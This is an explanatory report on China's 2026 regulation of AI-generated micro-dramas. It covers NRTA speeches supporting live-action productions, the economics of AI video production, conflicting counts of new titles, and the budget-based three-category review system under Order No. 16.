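# China's regulation of AI-made micro-dramas and its support for live-action productions

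## What China's broadcasting regulator said in November 2026

On 5 November 2026 an official of the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), China's regulator of broadcasting and online video, told a conference in Beijing that the agency's position was still to support micro-dramas with human actors and regulate those made with AI. A micro-drama is a serial with a continuous story and episodes of under 20 minutes, made mainly for phones. Episodes usually run for one to three minutes, according to CCTV+'s *China's micro-drama market doubles in 2025, reaching nearly 700 million viewers* (2026). Human actors do most of the performing in a live-action micro-drama, while software generates most of what the viewer sees in an AI micro-drama, whether it looks like animation or filmed people.

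More than half the country watches micro-dramas. NRTA officials reported nearly 700 million users for 2025 and more than 800 million in September 2026. Xinhua, the state news agency, put the figure at 850 million by December in *China to step up regulation on micro-dramas with vulgar, harmful content* (2026), but it called these "cumulative users", which may well be a different count. Viewers pay by the episode or watch advertisements, and the NRTA put the 2025 market at more than 100 billion yuan (about 15 billion US dollars), double that of 2024. All these numbers come from officials or state media.

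The platforms that stream the serials are legally responsible for what they carry. One of the largest is Hongguo, an app owned by ByteDance. The NRTA does much of its regulating through the platforms and the provincial broadcasting bureaus that supervise them.

The regulator is also supposed to help the business grow. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, lists micro-dramas as a new form of cultural business for the state to develop vigorously, the first time a plan outline has mentioned them in this way. Micro-dramas also air on ordinary television. Shen Jiequn (2026) reported in *AI剧发展快占比高，广电总局如何应对微短剧“新课题”* that 40 satellite channels showed 117 of them in the first eight months of 2026. AI micro-dramas made up more than nine tenths of new releases over the same months, so the official's promise to support live-action work applied to a small minority of new titles.

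### The speech of 5 November

The NRTA and Beijing's city government hosted the conference, an annual showcase for radio, television and online video, and more than 10,000 people attended, according to Qiu Wei (2026) in *2026中国广播电视精品创作大会开幕*. It opened on 4 November, and the forum on micro-dramas took place the following afternoon. Hongguo, a company that the official gave instructions to at the forum, was also one of its organisers.

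The Xinhua reporter Bai Ying (2026) gives the fullest account of the speech in *广电总局重申：扶持真人微短剧 规范AI微短剧*, but attributes it only to "a responsible official". The speaker was very probably He Biao, a deputy head of the NRTA. Guangming Online's *2026中国广播电视精品创作大会微短剧论坛在京举办* (2026) reports that he gave the forum the same message in slightly softer words, saying that one should see both sides of AI, keep supporting live-action dramas, and "regulate and guide" the AI ones.

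In Bai's account, the official defined support as upholding the central place of human creation, feeling and performance, and backing it with real help in funding, algorithms and awards. Some of this support was visible the same afternoon, when the arts bureau of the Communist Party's propaganda department published its selection of the year's micro-dramas and the NRTA published a list of projects it is supporting. (Guangming does not give the share of live-action titles on either list.) Help through algorithms is really a request to private firms, because the NRTA does not run any algorithms. Hongguo and rival apps use their own to choose which serial a viewer sees next, and a live-action title benefits only if the company changes how it ranks serials.

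The official said that regulating AI dramas does not mean they should stop developing. He used the phrase *wen liang ti zhi*, roughly "steady the volume, raise the quality". English reports translate the Chinese verb *guifan* as "regulate", but it can also mean bringing something up to a standard, so the slogan sounds a little less hostile in Chinese than in English.

"Steady the volume" is the most consequential phrase in the speech, and the vaguest. In both accounts, the official gave no number. AI had multiplied the number of new titles over the previous year, so the phrase could mean keeping output at its new high or reducing it somewhat, a difference that matters to producers planning new serials.

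He made more specific demands of the platforms, saying they must have people review everything they broadcast, improve their algorithms, and correct designs that lure viewers into compulsive watching. The NRTA would crack down harder on using AI to reword other people's scripts so the copying is hidden, making pirated remakes, and using faces and voices without permission. At the same forum, the industry's association and the Copyright Society of China issued a nonbinding appeal to protect people's likenesses and voices in AI micro-dramas.

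### The reasons he gave

Most of the speech was argument. Its most widely repeated line was that AI can generate images but "cannot generate lived experience", as Jiang Li (2026) rendered it in English in *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*, for the state-run Global Times. The official added that AI can assist a writer but cannot do all the thinking, and that the soul of a micro-drama comes from human feeling and creativity.

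This is a claim about art, so viewing figures cannot prove or refute it. It also does not fully support the policy. People can write, prompt, select and edit AI micro-dramas, drawing on their own lives as they do so. If lived experience is what matters, the argument supports human authorship in any kind of drama, not specifically the on-camera human performance that the policy favours. The official linked the two by including performance among the things that must remain human, which is a defensible view of acting but an additional premise.

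Two of his other reasons explain more of the policy. One was that bad money must not drive out good. He presumably meant that AI serials are so cheap to make and so plentiful that they can bury better work before anyone finds it. If that is true, it explains why the NRTA wants to steady the volume and why it cares so much about what algorithms recommend. The claim could be tested, but the speech, as reported, offered no evidence for it.

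The other was about trust. He said that deepfakes, stolen material and convincing fakes damage the reputation of the whole industry, as well as the works they copy. That is a good reason to punish theft, but not to prefer live-action dramas to AI dramas whose makers have paid for every face and voice.

He also praised the technology. He said AI is changing the industry, from scriptwriting to overseas sales, and that the industry should learn to use it well to support good work and drive innovation. "Technology itself has no values," he said, but the people who use it do. These remarks don't suggest that the regulator is preparing a ban. At a press conference in September, the NRTA had already described AI as a new engine for keeping China's lead in selling micro-dramas abroad. Because it wants those exports, it has little reason to shut down the cheapest way of making them.

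The regulator explained its reasons but gave few instructions. Platforms must have people check every title before release and must change parts of their algorithms. Makers of AI dramas must respect copyright and ethical limits. The regulator also promised state funding and awards, and warned of enforcement against the use of stolen faces and scripts.

### From September to December

The official said, correctly, that he was repeating himself. The best-known public statement of the policy came on 17 September, at a government press conference on broadcasting plans for the next five years. Wang Xiaoliang, who heads the NRTA department for online programmes, said that "live-action dramas are the mainstay of quality productions", as translated in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and that they deserved strong support. He promised money and said the NRTA was guiding platforms to open special sections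 for live-action work. AI dramas had to carry labels, and platforms had to insist on permission for the use of faces and voices. Wang said that AI is a tool and people are the creators, and that the faster AI dramas grow, the tighter the control of content must be.

Eleven days later, at a meeting on its programme of supported works, the NRTA gave instructions to keep supporting live-action dramas and to guide AI dramas towards "healthy and regulated development", as The Paper reported in *广电总局：持续支持真人微短剧，引导AI剧健康规范发展* (2026). On 9 October People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a commentary on the same theme, *扶持真人剧，扶持精品创作（艺海观澜）* (2026), whose title roughly means "support live-action dramas, support quality work".

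So by 5 November anyone in the business had heard the slogan several times. Zhang Cenyan (2026) noted in *文化湃｜AI生成有“速度”，但影视创作还需真人底色的“温度”* that the support plan behind it dated from May. The principle that micro-dramas must be checked before release goes back at least to an NRTA notice of February 2024, which required every micro-drama to have either a licence or a completed registration. The NRTA published that notice only a year after issuing it, according to Xinhua reporter Wang Peng (2025).

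Some of the November wording goes beyond what the press reported in September. Wang had spoken of control at every stage, but the reports of his remarks do not mention human review of every title, the phrase "steady the volume", or the promise of help through algorithms and awards. The November wording also refers specifically to AI rewording of scripts, while Wang had spoken more generally of infringement and piracy. These additions are refinements, and only the demand for human review would cost a platform much money.

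The more substantial new development came a day later, on 6 November, when Xinhua reported that the NRTA had begun a campaign against vulgar and repetitive micro-dramas, running from 1 November to the end of December. A summer campaign had eight targets, including soft pornography, money worship, violent revenge and piracy, but Bai's June report, *广电总局部署微短剧有害低俗和侵权盗版专项治理* (2026), did not list AI among them. In November the NRTA gave AI as its reason for acting again, saying that the quality of AI micro-dramas was uneven and that the technology was helping vulgar content to rebound, according to Xinhua's *国家广播电视总局部署开展新一轮微短剧专项治理工作* (2026).

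The announcement credits the summer campaign with real improvement but also uses the word "rebound", which suggests that inspectors had removed serials and AI producers had then released more. The new targets are consistent with this. They include stolen faces and voices, serials that reappear under a new title or with the hero's name changed, and home pages that repeatedly recommend the same plot.

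On 23 November the NRTA repeated the slogan at a seminar on micro-dramas about the Long March, the Communist army's retreat across China in the 1930s. This time the AI half came first. National Business Daily's *广电总局：持续实施“微短剧精品创作传播计划” 规范AI微短剧发展* (2026) summarises the message as a call to regulate the development of AI micro-dramas, support live-action dramas, and "prevent technology from going off course". The order carries little weight, because the NRTA also told the industry at the seminar to embrace new technology, with art as the foundation and technology in its service, and to follow the rules on permission for using copyrighted work, likenesses and voices, according to Yicai's *国家广播电视总局：要坚持“艺术+技术”，不断提升微短剧的表现力、传播力、影响力* (2026).

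On 1 December, the NRTA called platforms and provincial bureaus to a meeting in Beijing and set out eight measures. He Biao spoke again, this time under his own name, as did executives from Hongguo, Tencent and Kuaishou, according to People's Daily's *广电总局部署微短剧专项治理* (2026). Some measures turned the general language of 5 November into specific requirements. Platforms had been told to correct designs that encourage compulsive watching; now they must stop paying viewers cash to watch by the end of the year, and must remind them more often to take a break. The NRTA also repeated its demand that humans review everything, and included older titles in the clean-up. People who upload their own serials must use a dedicated channel, where the platform reviews every serial.

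The measures also require platforms to sharply reduce the share of stories about domineering chief executives, rebirth, time travel and a few other popular themes, and forbid them to give such stories extra weight in their algorithms. The remaining measures cover harmful content, the protection of minors, checks on platforms' licences, and heavier penalties.

Neither People's Daily nor Xinhua, in their reports of the December meeting, mentions the slogan, support for live-action dramas or the regulation of AI dramas as a class. The eight measures apply to micro-dramas regardless of how they were made. That need not mean a change of policy, since the meeting was about vulgarity and addiction, and most of the titles it affects will be AI-made anyway. But the toughest instructions of the period are about content and app design, and they cover a live-action serial about a domineering chief executive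 as much as an AI-made one.

### What a speech can and cannot do

An official's speech creates no legal duty and cannot make an act punishable, because under China's Administrative Penalty Law only laws, regulations and formal rules can establish a penalty. The relevant formal rule is the Measures for the Development and Management of Micro-Dramas, NRTA Order No. 16, in force since 1 September 2026. It covers review, licences and labels, and the NRTA called for strict enforcement of these provisions at the meeting of 28 September.

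The June draft already required review before release. According to Global Times' *China releases draft regulation on micro-drama development* (2026), broadcasting authorities had to approve the larger or more sensitive productions, and platforms had to check the smallest ones themselves. A platform that skips a review the Measures require is therefore breaking a rule, but the speech alone does not oblige platforms to boost live-action dramas in their recommendations.

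In practice, the regulator's speeches differ less from its rules than it might seem, because the same agency issues both and runs the enforcement campaigns. In the summer campaign, it told provincial authorities to carry out inspections and random checks, and required platforms and production companies to inspect themselves, according to the journalist Patrick Frater's *China Simultaneously Regulates and Promotes the Micro Drama Sector*. Penalties in the current campaign include public criticism and a halt to new episodes, which is serious for a business that sells stories by the episode. A platform manager who hears a deputy head of the NRTA ask for human review of every title will probably start hiring reviewers without first checking whether a written rule requires it.

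Speeches also matter because the rule is unfinished. The June draft left the detailed standards for classifying micro-dramas to the regulator, which could adjust them as the industry changed. At the 1 December meeting, the NRTA called for faster work on the implementing rules for the Measures. Until the agency issues those rules, platforms have to work out from speeches like He Biao's how it intends to use its existing powers.

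## How AI came to make most new micro-dramas

The regulator was reacting to a change that had taken less than a year. In October 2025 makers added about 1,000 AI serials to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In March 2026 they added 50,000, according to Yicai's *12万部涌入，AI短剧杀疯了！* (2026).

AI serials had found an audience before that. An early hit, a 2025 fantasy adventure about hunters in China's north-east, passed 40 million views on Douyin in three days, according to SHINE's *AI-generated micro dramas making waves in China*. By the start of 2026, makers were releasing more than 10,000 animated AI serials a month, according to DataEye, a firm that sells industry data, cited in a Xinhua article on the World Internet Conference website (2026).

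In February 2026, ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0, a model that generates video from written instructions and reference pictures. The people in its videos looked real enough to pass for actors. A month later, Caixin's *China's Short Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom* (2026) reported that the newest models had cut production time to under five days and costs to about a tenth of the traditional level.

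Studios had a financial reason to switch to AI as well as better tools. Hongguo stopped guaranteeing payments to mid-sized live-action studios in late February, according to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026). Many studios therefore lost their safest income in the same month that a cheap alternative arrived, so it's hard to say how many would have switched for the technology alone.

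### From script to finished episode

Making an AI micro-drama resembles making an animated film, except that software does nearly all the drawing. The maker starts with a script, often adapted from a web novel, and software helps at this stage too. An editor at Huace, a film and television company, said its in-house model takes about half an hour to assess whether a novel of 1.2 million characters would adapt well, as Xinhua's Zhang Yunlong (2026) reported in *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality*. Hongguo and other large platforms have adapted language models to short drama and use data on viewers' behaviour to adjust a script's pacing, according to TechNode (2026).

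The maker then generates pictures of each character and setting, picks the best, and uses it as a reference for every later shot. A video model does not carry a character's face over from one clip to the next, so the maker has to supply it again each time. Some studios reuse these pictures across serials. In *Romance and suspense are carrying Chinese AI micro-dramas abroad* (Huang Lanlan, 2026), Ni Kaomeng, who started an industry alliance for AI content, describes libraries of "actors" and "scenes".

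The maker then divides the script into shots and describes who is in each one, what happens and how the camera moves. This used to require some knowledge of film, but newer tools called agents, which carry out several steps from a single request, can fill in the technical language.

The description and the reference pictures go into a video model, which returns a short clip. Besides Seedance, many makers use Kling, a model from the video platform Kuaishou. A Kuaishou manager said Kling had served more than 60 million creators by April and generated over 600 million videos (Yang Ziyan, 2026, *AI短剧半年规模超220亿 产业爆发重塑内容生产逻辑*). Caixin reported that demand for Seedance was so high after its launch that a single shot could take more than an hour, and that some people worked through the night to avoid the queue.

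The maker then has to choose among the clips, because the output is partly random. The trade calls the process "drawing cards", since a maker who gets a bad clip generates another. A director told Caixin that generating video accounts for more than 95% of the cost of an AI serial, so the number of draws largely determines the budget. For each clip in the finished serial, the maker pays for about 1.1 clips if nine in ten are usable, but five if only one in five is.

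Estimates of that success rate vary widely. People in the industry told Xinhua in April that more than 90% of generated footage was usable. Huang Qiang, a vice president of the technology company Kunlun Tech, said in November that even with the best models, his company had never succeeded more than 20% of the time in turning a batch of 100 clips into one good drama. Both figures can be right, because a clip that looks fine alone may be unusable next to others in which the heroine's face or the colour of her coat is different. Huang blamed the low rate on badly organised production rather than the models.

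The last steps are adding the voices, which software can also generate, and editing. For serials sold abroad, software can translate and dub the dialogue. Before the formal review begins, some platforms automatically check for visual defects, possible infringement and recurring faces.

CCTV's finance channel complained in June that AI characters have stiff expressions and cannot show an emotion building up, according to a summary in TMTPost's *中国短剧行业走向精品化，一季度AI短剧占比达95%* (2026). Characters have also changed appearance from one episode to the next, though TechNode reports that platforms now have tools to prevent this. He Tianping, who teaches journalism at Renmin University, told Xinhua that characters may behave without any coherent logic.

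State media support the official preference for human actors, so they have a reason to emphasize these faults. Some of the complaints also date from the spring. But people who make AI dramas report problems too. Cai Yiming, the chief technology officer of an AI animation company, said in November that no model can yet plan a story and its images precisely, so people still have to do that planning.

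Some studios therefore combine the two methods, filming emotional close-ups with actors and generating crowds and landscapes with AI. CCTV said this saves nearly 60% of the cost of effects and locations. These serials are hard to classify as either live-action or AI.

### What one series cost

Making AI micro-dramas now requires little training, as one creator's experience shows. *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas*, an article by Lu Yan (2026) in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, describes a creator who calls himself A Yan and who had studied civil engineering and worked in foreign trade. He spent two months writing his own prompts, with almost no results. Then he switched to OiiOii, a Shanghai company's AI agent that turns an idea into characters, scenes, a storyboard and finished clips. He could ask for hundreds of swords attacking monsters, and OiiOii would plan the shot.

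In his series, *Through the Classic of Mountains and Seas*, the Monkey King and other heroes of Chinese legend travel through the lands described in an ancient book of mythical geography. The series took a month to make and cost just over 10,000 yuan (about 1,500 US dollars). A three-minute episode cost 1,000 to 2,000 yuan, or roughly 330 to 670 yuan a minute, so the budget would cover five to ten episodes.

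His following grew from tens of thousands to a million within two weeks, and the most popular episode drew more than 4.5 million likes. Douyin offered him an exclusive contract, which he said basically covered his costs. He says he now earns several times his office salary each month, though he still has the office job, on flexible hours.

A live-action series costs far more. An official in Zhengzhou's Jinshui district, which has a large micro-drama studio, told Xinhua that 100 episodes cost between 300,000 and 800,000 yuan. If each episode lasts one minute, that is 3,000 to 8,000 yuan a minute, about ten times the cost of A Yan's method. If each lasts two minutes, it is about five times the cost. A director who moved from live-action to AI work told Xinhua that an AI drama may cost a tenth as much as a live-action one of similar quality.

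This comparison understates the cost of AI, because A Yan's figure seems to leave out his own time. A live-action budget has to cover a crew of nearly 40, by Caixin's account, for a week of preparation and three to five days of shooting. Other well-known AI budgets also leave out labour. Press reports give a cost of 3,000 yuan for at least three AI works: *Huo Qubing* (about a Han dynasty general), *The Persian Revenge* and *Zombie Scavenger*. The Standard's *Short AI films shake up micro drama industry* (2026) pointed out that the sum for *Huo Qubing* did not include the salaries of a crew of 20. At 5,000 yuan a month, which Caixin gives as a graduate's pay in AI drama production, those 20 people would cost 100,000 yuan a month.

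Reported costs vary widely. A Beijing producer told Caixin that larger firms in Hangzhou can make a 100-minute AI serial every three to seven days for less than 20,000 yuan. The studio Jiangyou Culture told Yicai it spends 70,000 to 80,000 yuan on each title.

The price of premium AI serials may be rising. In November, Yicai Global's *Making Money From AI Comic Dramas Gets Harder as Platform Payouts Shrink* (2026) put it at 800 to 1,500 yuan a minute, or about 100,000 yuan for 100 minutes, and reported that computing costs per episode had risen from 17 yuan to between 80 and 100. Even so, 100,000 yuan is a third of the cheapest live-action budget in Jinshui. Live-action costs have also been rising, and Xinmin (2026) reported that by July budgets above a million yuan were no longer surprising in the industry.

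### From cartoons to lifelike faces

Many of the early AI serials were animated. The trade calls animated serials *manju*, or comic dramas, and they may be 2D or 3D. In photorealistic AI dramas, the generated characters look like filmed people. By June, photorealistic serials made up more than 70% of AI titles on Douyin and animated ones less than 28%, according to DataEye figures in Yang's article.

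The China Netcasting Services Association, the industry's national body, put the photorealistic share of AI dramas even higher, at nearly 90% in the second quarter. The figure comes from its guide for writers, which China News Service's *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026) summarises. The two figures cover different periods and probably different platforms.

This shift matters more for the policy than the total number of AI titles does. A photorealistic serial about a bad marriage competes directly with live-action dramas for the same viewers, while an animated serial about gods and dragons shows them what most live-action crews could never afford to film. The association found that more than 60% of AI dramas had realistic subjects, and that photorealistic ones mostly copied popular live-action genres and made little use of AI's advantages in fantasy. So the danger the official raised in November, when he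 warned that bad money must not drive out good, comes mainly from photorealistic drama.

Photorealistic serials can also confuse viewers. A woman watching serials on the Shanghai metro told Huang that she could barely tell what was real without looking closely. This confusion is the practical reason for labels and for rules on whose face a generated character may resemble.

### Two counts that do not fit together

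Wang Xiaoliang of the NRTA said in September that 430,000 micro-dramas came out between January and August, 13 times as many as in all of 2025, and that more than nine tenths of them were AI-made (Chen Hanyang, 2026, *前8个月上线微短剧43万部 AI剧占比超九成*). The association's figures, which Lu cites, show a much lower AI share for the first half of the year. The separate Beijing Netcasting Services Association later published a nine-month total consistent with the NRTA's share.

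| Period in 2026 | Who counted | All new titles | AI | Live-action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | China association (Lu) | 128,000 | 122,000 (95%) | 6,000 |
| April–June | China association (Lu) | 239,000 | 153,000 (64%) | 86,000 |
| January–June | Sum of the two quarters | 367,000 | 275,000 (75%) | 92,000 |
| January–August | NRTA (Chen) | 430,000 | over 387,000 (over 90%) | under 43,000 |
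| January–September | Beijing association (Zhang Yunlong) | 490,000 | over 441,000 (over 90%) | under 49,000 |

(Some of these figures are simple subtractions or percentages of the published ones, and they treat every title as either AI or live-action.)

The two series cannot both be correct if they use the same definition. The China association counted 92,000 live-action titles by the end of June, while the NRTA's figures imply fewer than 43,000 by the end of August. Given the association's count, AI's share for the eight months could not exceed 79%, even if every title released in July and August was an AI drama. Removals do not explain the gap, because more than nine tenths of the material that platforms took down was AI work, and excluding it would lower AI's share.

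The association's figure of 86,000 live-action titles in the second quarter is suspicious. If 430,000 is 13 times the total for 2025, then about 33,000 micro-dramas of every kind came out that year, and live-action makers alone would have released more than two and a half times as many in three months. The figure is also more than 21 times the 4,016 short dramas that, according to Xinmin, crews shot in all of 2025 at Hengdian, China's best-known film-making centre. Filming was also in a slump at the time. An executive in Xi'an estimated that live-action production had fallen by 70 to 80%, and in early June Caixin reported only a slight recovery since May.

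The association also reported that the number of larger productions registered with the authorities rose by 26% from the first quarter to the second, to 461. That fits a modest recovery, whereas the counts in the table imply that live-action releases rose fourteenfold.

So the association probably counted something besides newly filmed serials in the spring. Platforms may have re-released old live-action titles, or the count may have begun to include serials that ordinary users film and upload. It may also count a serial more than once if several apps carry it. Some unlabeled photorealistic AI dramas could have been counted as live-action. These are guesses, because in the press accounts neither the NRTA nor the association explained what it counts as a release or how it classifies a serial that mixes acting with AI.

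The association's own figures also differ slightly. Live-action work made up about 5% of the first quarter in its counts, but a tenth in its guide. In August, Guangming Daily's *AI重塑微短剧生态* (2026) repeated the AI shares of over 95% for the first quarter and over 60% for the second, a month before Wang gave his figure of more than 90%.

The totals also look odd. If the two series measured the same thing, makers released about 80,000 titles a month in the second quarter, about 31,000 a month in July and August, and 60,000 in September. The summer campaign against harmful content may have slowed releases temporarily, but subtracting one organisation's total from another's can easily produce a false dip like this.

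The NRTA's share is probably more accurate for newly made serials. Whichever count is used, AI made at least three quarters of the new titles in the first half of the year. It is still uncertain whether live-action drama recovered strongly in the spring, as the association's guide claims. Until the association explains that rise, it is not reliable evidence of whether official support is working.

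### Hits, losses and viewing

Very few of these serials succeed. In a speech, Huang Qiang of Kunlun Tech counted about 2,450 hits among the 490,000 titles of the first nine months, or 0.5%. Zhang Yunlong's report of the speech doesn't define a hit, but DataEye's figures for Douyin show a similar share. Of the 221,900 AI dramas that appeared there in the first half of the year, 1,055, or about 0.5%, passed 100 million plays. Yicai Global reports that 1.3% passed 50 million.

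Two other data firms, Enlightent and Guduo, found that fewer than 0.1% of AI comic dramas were hits. They used a stricter test, counting a serial as a hit only if its makers could keep buying more advertising for it and still earn back more than they spent.

These rates are weaker evidence about the quality of AI drama than they seem, because viewers' time is limited and the number of titles grew about fifteenfold in a year. If 2025's roughly 33,000 titles had included the same 2,450 hits, the rate would have been about 7%. Huang's count also includes live-action titles, for which he gave no separate rate.

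Making AI micro-dramas has become a risky business. People in the industry told Yicai Global that platforms now pay 5 to 10 yuan per 10,000 views, down from 30 to 100 yuan in the second half of 2025. At the new rates, a premium AI serial that cost 100,000 yuan needs 100 to 200 million views to pay for itself from that income alone. Only about one in 200 AI titles on Douyin got that many views in the first half of the year.

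Cheap serials can lose money too. One creator, working alone, spent about 1,715 yuan on a 12-episode serial with a total length of about 20 minutes. It came out in September and had earned 19.64 yuan by the end of the month. Later payments brought the total to a few dozen yuan. Yicai Global calls his case representative, and it is more typical than that of A Yan, who has a million followers.

The most popular AI serials, however, attract enormous audiences. One about a banished wife who farms the frontier and raises a god of war was the first to pass 2 billion plays on Douyin, and it gained most of them in June, according to Yang. An AI serial also topped Hongguo's popularity ranking on 5 April. DataEye estimates that more than 600 million people in China had watched AI short dramas by mid-year, though that figure doesn't measure how much they watched.

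AI serials' share of micro-drama viewing is much less clear than their share of titles. Enlightent and Guduo found it was far smaller, but Yicai Global's account of their survey gives no percentage. According to The Standard, AI titles held 38% of the places in a top-100 chart for January 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. That was before Seedance 2.0 came out, so their share of the chart may well be higher now.

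DataEye expects AI dramas to bring in up to 40 billion yuan in 2026, in a market it expects to exceed 120 billion. If both forecasts are right and use the same definition of the market, AI dramas will bring in at most about a third of the revenue, even though they make up at least three quarters of new titles.

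## The three categories in the September 2026 rules

Makers released more than 1,500 new AI micro-dramas a day in the first half of 2026, according to Legal Daily's *《微短剧发展管理办法》施行划出11条内容红线 推动行业从“拼数量”转向“拼质量”* (2026), citing the netcasting association's figures. Officials cannot watch that many, so the Measures divide micro-dramas into three categories by budget and subject. Officials review the finished work in Categories One and Two, while platforms review everything in Category Three. The budget limits are much lower for AI micro-dramas than for live-action ones, but AI titles cost so little to make that most probably still fall into Category Three.

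### From draft to rule

The NRTA published a draft on 24 June 2026 and invited comments by email or post until 23 July. It adopted the final text four days later, on 27 July. Cao Shumin, the agency's head, signed it as Order No. 16 on 30 July, and Xinhua's *9月1日起，《微短剧发展管理办法》正式施行* (2026) carried it the next day.

Caixin's *China Proposes New Rules for Booming Micro-Drama Industry* (2026) described the draft as the country's first industry-wide rules for micro-dramas. It was the first formal rule, but the three-level system was already more than two years old. Xinhua's Wang Peng reported that the February 2024 notice divided micro-dramas into "key", "ordinary" and "other" titles. From June 2024, according to Xinmin Weekly (2025), the NRTA oversaw titles with budgets of 1 million yuan or more, provincial bureaus handled those between 300,000 and 1 million, and platforms handled the rest.

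The Measures keep most of that system and make it a formal rule. They apply to any micro-drama shown to the public in China, including on television, in cars and on wearable devices.

The consultation changed little. The definitions of the three categories and the article on AI are identical in the draft and the final text. The most substantive change to the list of banned content concerns religion. The draft banned content that goes against the state's religious policy or insults religious belief. The final text bans only content that incites people to undermine the policy. It no longer mentions insults to belief, though it still bans promoting cults and superstition.

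Other changes are smaller. The final rules make provincial bureaus clearly responsible for checking Category Two plans before production, whereas the draft only allowed them to set up a system for doing so. The NRTA also dropped a sentence that left the form and order of credits to the cast and crew's contracts. Throughout the final text, a comma separates the Chinese words for "filming" and "producing", which the draft ran together. The new wording fits a serial produced without filming, though the change may only be tidying.

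The chapters on creation, review and broadcasting do not favour human actors. They encourage the use of new technology, and the only article about AI requires makers and platforms to follow existing state rules and label every episode. However, Article 30 gives the NRTA "macro-level control" over the proportion, timing and prominent recommendation of the micro-dramas that platforms show. This is probably the best legal basis for the official's promise in November to steady the volume, and the NRTA could also use it to favour live-action work. The article does not specify what the proportion is measured against or how the agency would set it.

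### What happens to a title in each category

A Category One title needs official approval twice. Before production starts, the company applies to its provincial broadcasting bureau, or directly to the NRTA if it reports to the NRTA. The company must hold a licence to produce radio and television programmes, unless it is a broadcaster, and it submits a form and a plot summary. On sensitive subjects, officials consult other departments where they think it necessary, which for a police story presumably means the police. The NRTA then checks the application and posts the title and the company's name online.

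The Measures call this step "filing", but it is closer to asking permission, because the company has to apply before it starts work and officials will not post a title whose content breaks the rules. If the company changes the main characters' roles or the overall direction of the plot, it must file again. Changing the title requires only an amendment.

The company then submits the finished serial, with subtitles and time codes, a list of the credits and song lyrics that appear on screen, and proof of permission for any foreigners it hired. Officials have 20 days from accepting the application to decide, including ten for experts to review the work. They can issue a distribution licence, refuse in writing with reasons, or send back a list of changes for the company to make before resubmitting. A company may not submit a serial in another province while it is under review or after it has failed.

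The wait can be longer than 20 days because the Measures set no time limit for the filing stage, and a serial that needs changes goes through review again. For an AI serial, even a prompt official review may take several times as long as the production. Because officials review a completed work, the maker also cannot write later episodes in response to viewers' reactions to the first ones. Even after a serial is licensed, the NRTA can order changes or stop the broadcast if it decides that the public interest requires it.

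For Category Two, provincial officials usually review the finished work and issue a numbered approval document. Filing before production is less strict in this category. Provinces may apply the Category One procedure and write their own detailed rules, and the Measures encourage them to ask for fewer documents and decide faster. Some had already started to do so. Shanghai, for example, promised in its plan for AI micro-dramas to check filings for "ordinary" titles within two working days and finished works within five.

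The platform reviews a Category Three title, and no official has to see it before release. The platform gives the title a programme number and reports the number and the title's details to the regulator through an online system. If several platforms carry the same serial, each must do its own review and use its own number.

Every micro-drama must show its licence, approval or programme number at the beginning, so viewers who know the system can tell who checked it. A serial without a number may not be shown or compete for awards. The Measures also encourage platforms to schedule titles with a licence or approval document ahead of others, which gives producers a modest incentive to seek official review.

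Short, non-professional videos that resemble micro-dramas fall outside this system. The Measures require platforms only to monitor them and deal with problems quickly, though the NRTA's instructions of 1 December are stricter.

### Banned content and penalties

The same content bans apply to all three categories and to trailers and advertisements for micro-dramas. Many of these bans are political, covering attacks on the constitution or national unity, leaks of state secrets, incitement of ethnic hatred, mockery of official heroes and martyrs, and distortion of revolutionary history. Others protect private individuals from defamation and invasion of privacy, and minors from harm.

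The items most relevant to ordinary micro-dramas concern morals and public order. They ban the promotion of obscenity, gambling, drug use, money worship and extravagance, as well as discrimination. They also forbid makers to play up violence or teach people how to commit crimes. The eleventh item bans anything that other laws and rules prohibit.

Some of these terms leave a reviewer a great deal of discretion. The Measures don't define "money worship", for example. Many micro-dramas are about a humble hero who turns out to be powerful and humiliates everyone who looked down on him. If his power is a fortune, the reviewer has to decide whether the serial promotes money worship or merely has a rich hero. For a Category Three title, the platform's reviewer decides first, and the regulator may disagree later.

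If a company makes, promotes or shows banned content, provincial or national officials order it to correct the problem and may suspend new episodes. For serious cases, and for showing a micro-drama without authorisation, the Measures refer to the penalties in the 1997 Regulations on Radio and Television Administration, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. The NRTA has to rely on those penalties because an agency's own rules can establish only warnings, public criticism and limited fines.

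The Measures penalize companies that depart from the plot they filed, show a version other than the one officials approved, or take a serial to another authority during review. These companies face a warning or public criticism, and possibly a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine is about the whole budget of a premium 100-minute AI serial, so it would hurt a small studio but have little effect on a large platform.

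### The budget thresholds

The Measures describe budgets only as "larger", "relatively not large" and "lower", and leave the NRTA to set the figures. Its department for online programmes did so in a notice of 17 August, two weeks before the Measures took effect.

| Category | Live-action budget (yuan) | AI budget (yuan) | Who reviews the finished work | What the title receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
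| One | 3 million or more | 800,000 or more | Provincial bureau or NRTA | Distribution licence |
| Two | 1 million to under 3 million | 300,000 to under 800,000 | Provincial bureau or NRTA | Approval document |
| Three | Under 1 million | Under 300,000 | Platform | Programme number |

A micro-drama goes into Category One, whatever its budget, if its main plot involves a sensitive subject. The sensitive subjects are politics, the military, diplomacy, national security, ethnic affairs, religion, the courts, the police, and the "united front" (the Communist Party's work with groups outside it). Interactive dramas, in which viewers choose between branches of the plot, follow the live-action or AI thresholds depending on how most of their content was made.

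A family drama with a budget of 900,000 yuan belongs in Category Three if actors perform it, and only the platform has to review it. If AI generates the drama, it belongs in Category One, and the company needs a production licence, must file the plot before starting, and must get officials to approve the finished drama.

An AI police story that costs 20,000 yuan is also in Category One. This could be a serious obstacle for someone like A Yan, because an individual without a production licence cannot file a Category One title. He would have to work through a licensed company or choose another subject. But the wording covers only stories whose *main* plot involves the police, so a romance whose hero is a detective might stay in Category Three.

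The AI thresholds are slightly older than the rest of the table. The same department set them at 800,000 and 300,000 yuan in a notice of 25 June, a day after it published the draft. The thresholds applied from 1 July, and the notice used the old category names "key", "ordinary" and "other". The department explained that AI had greatly reduced production costs.

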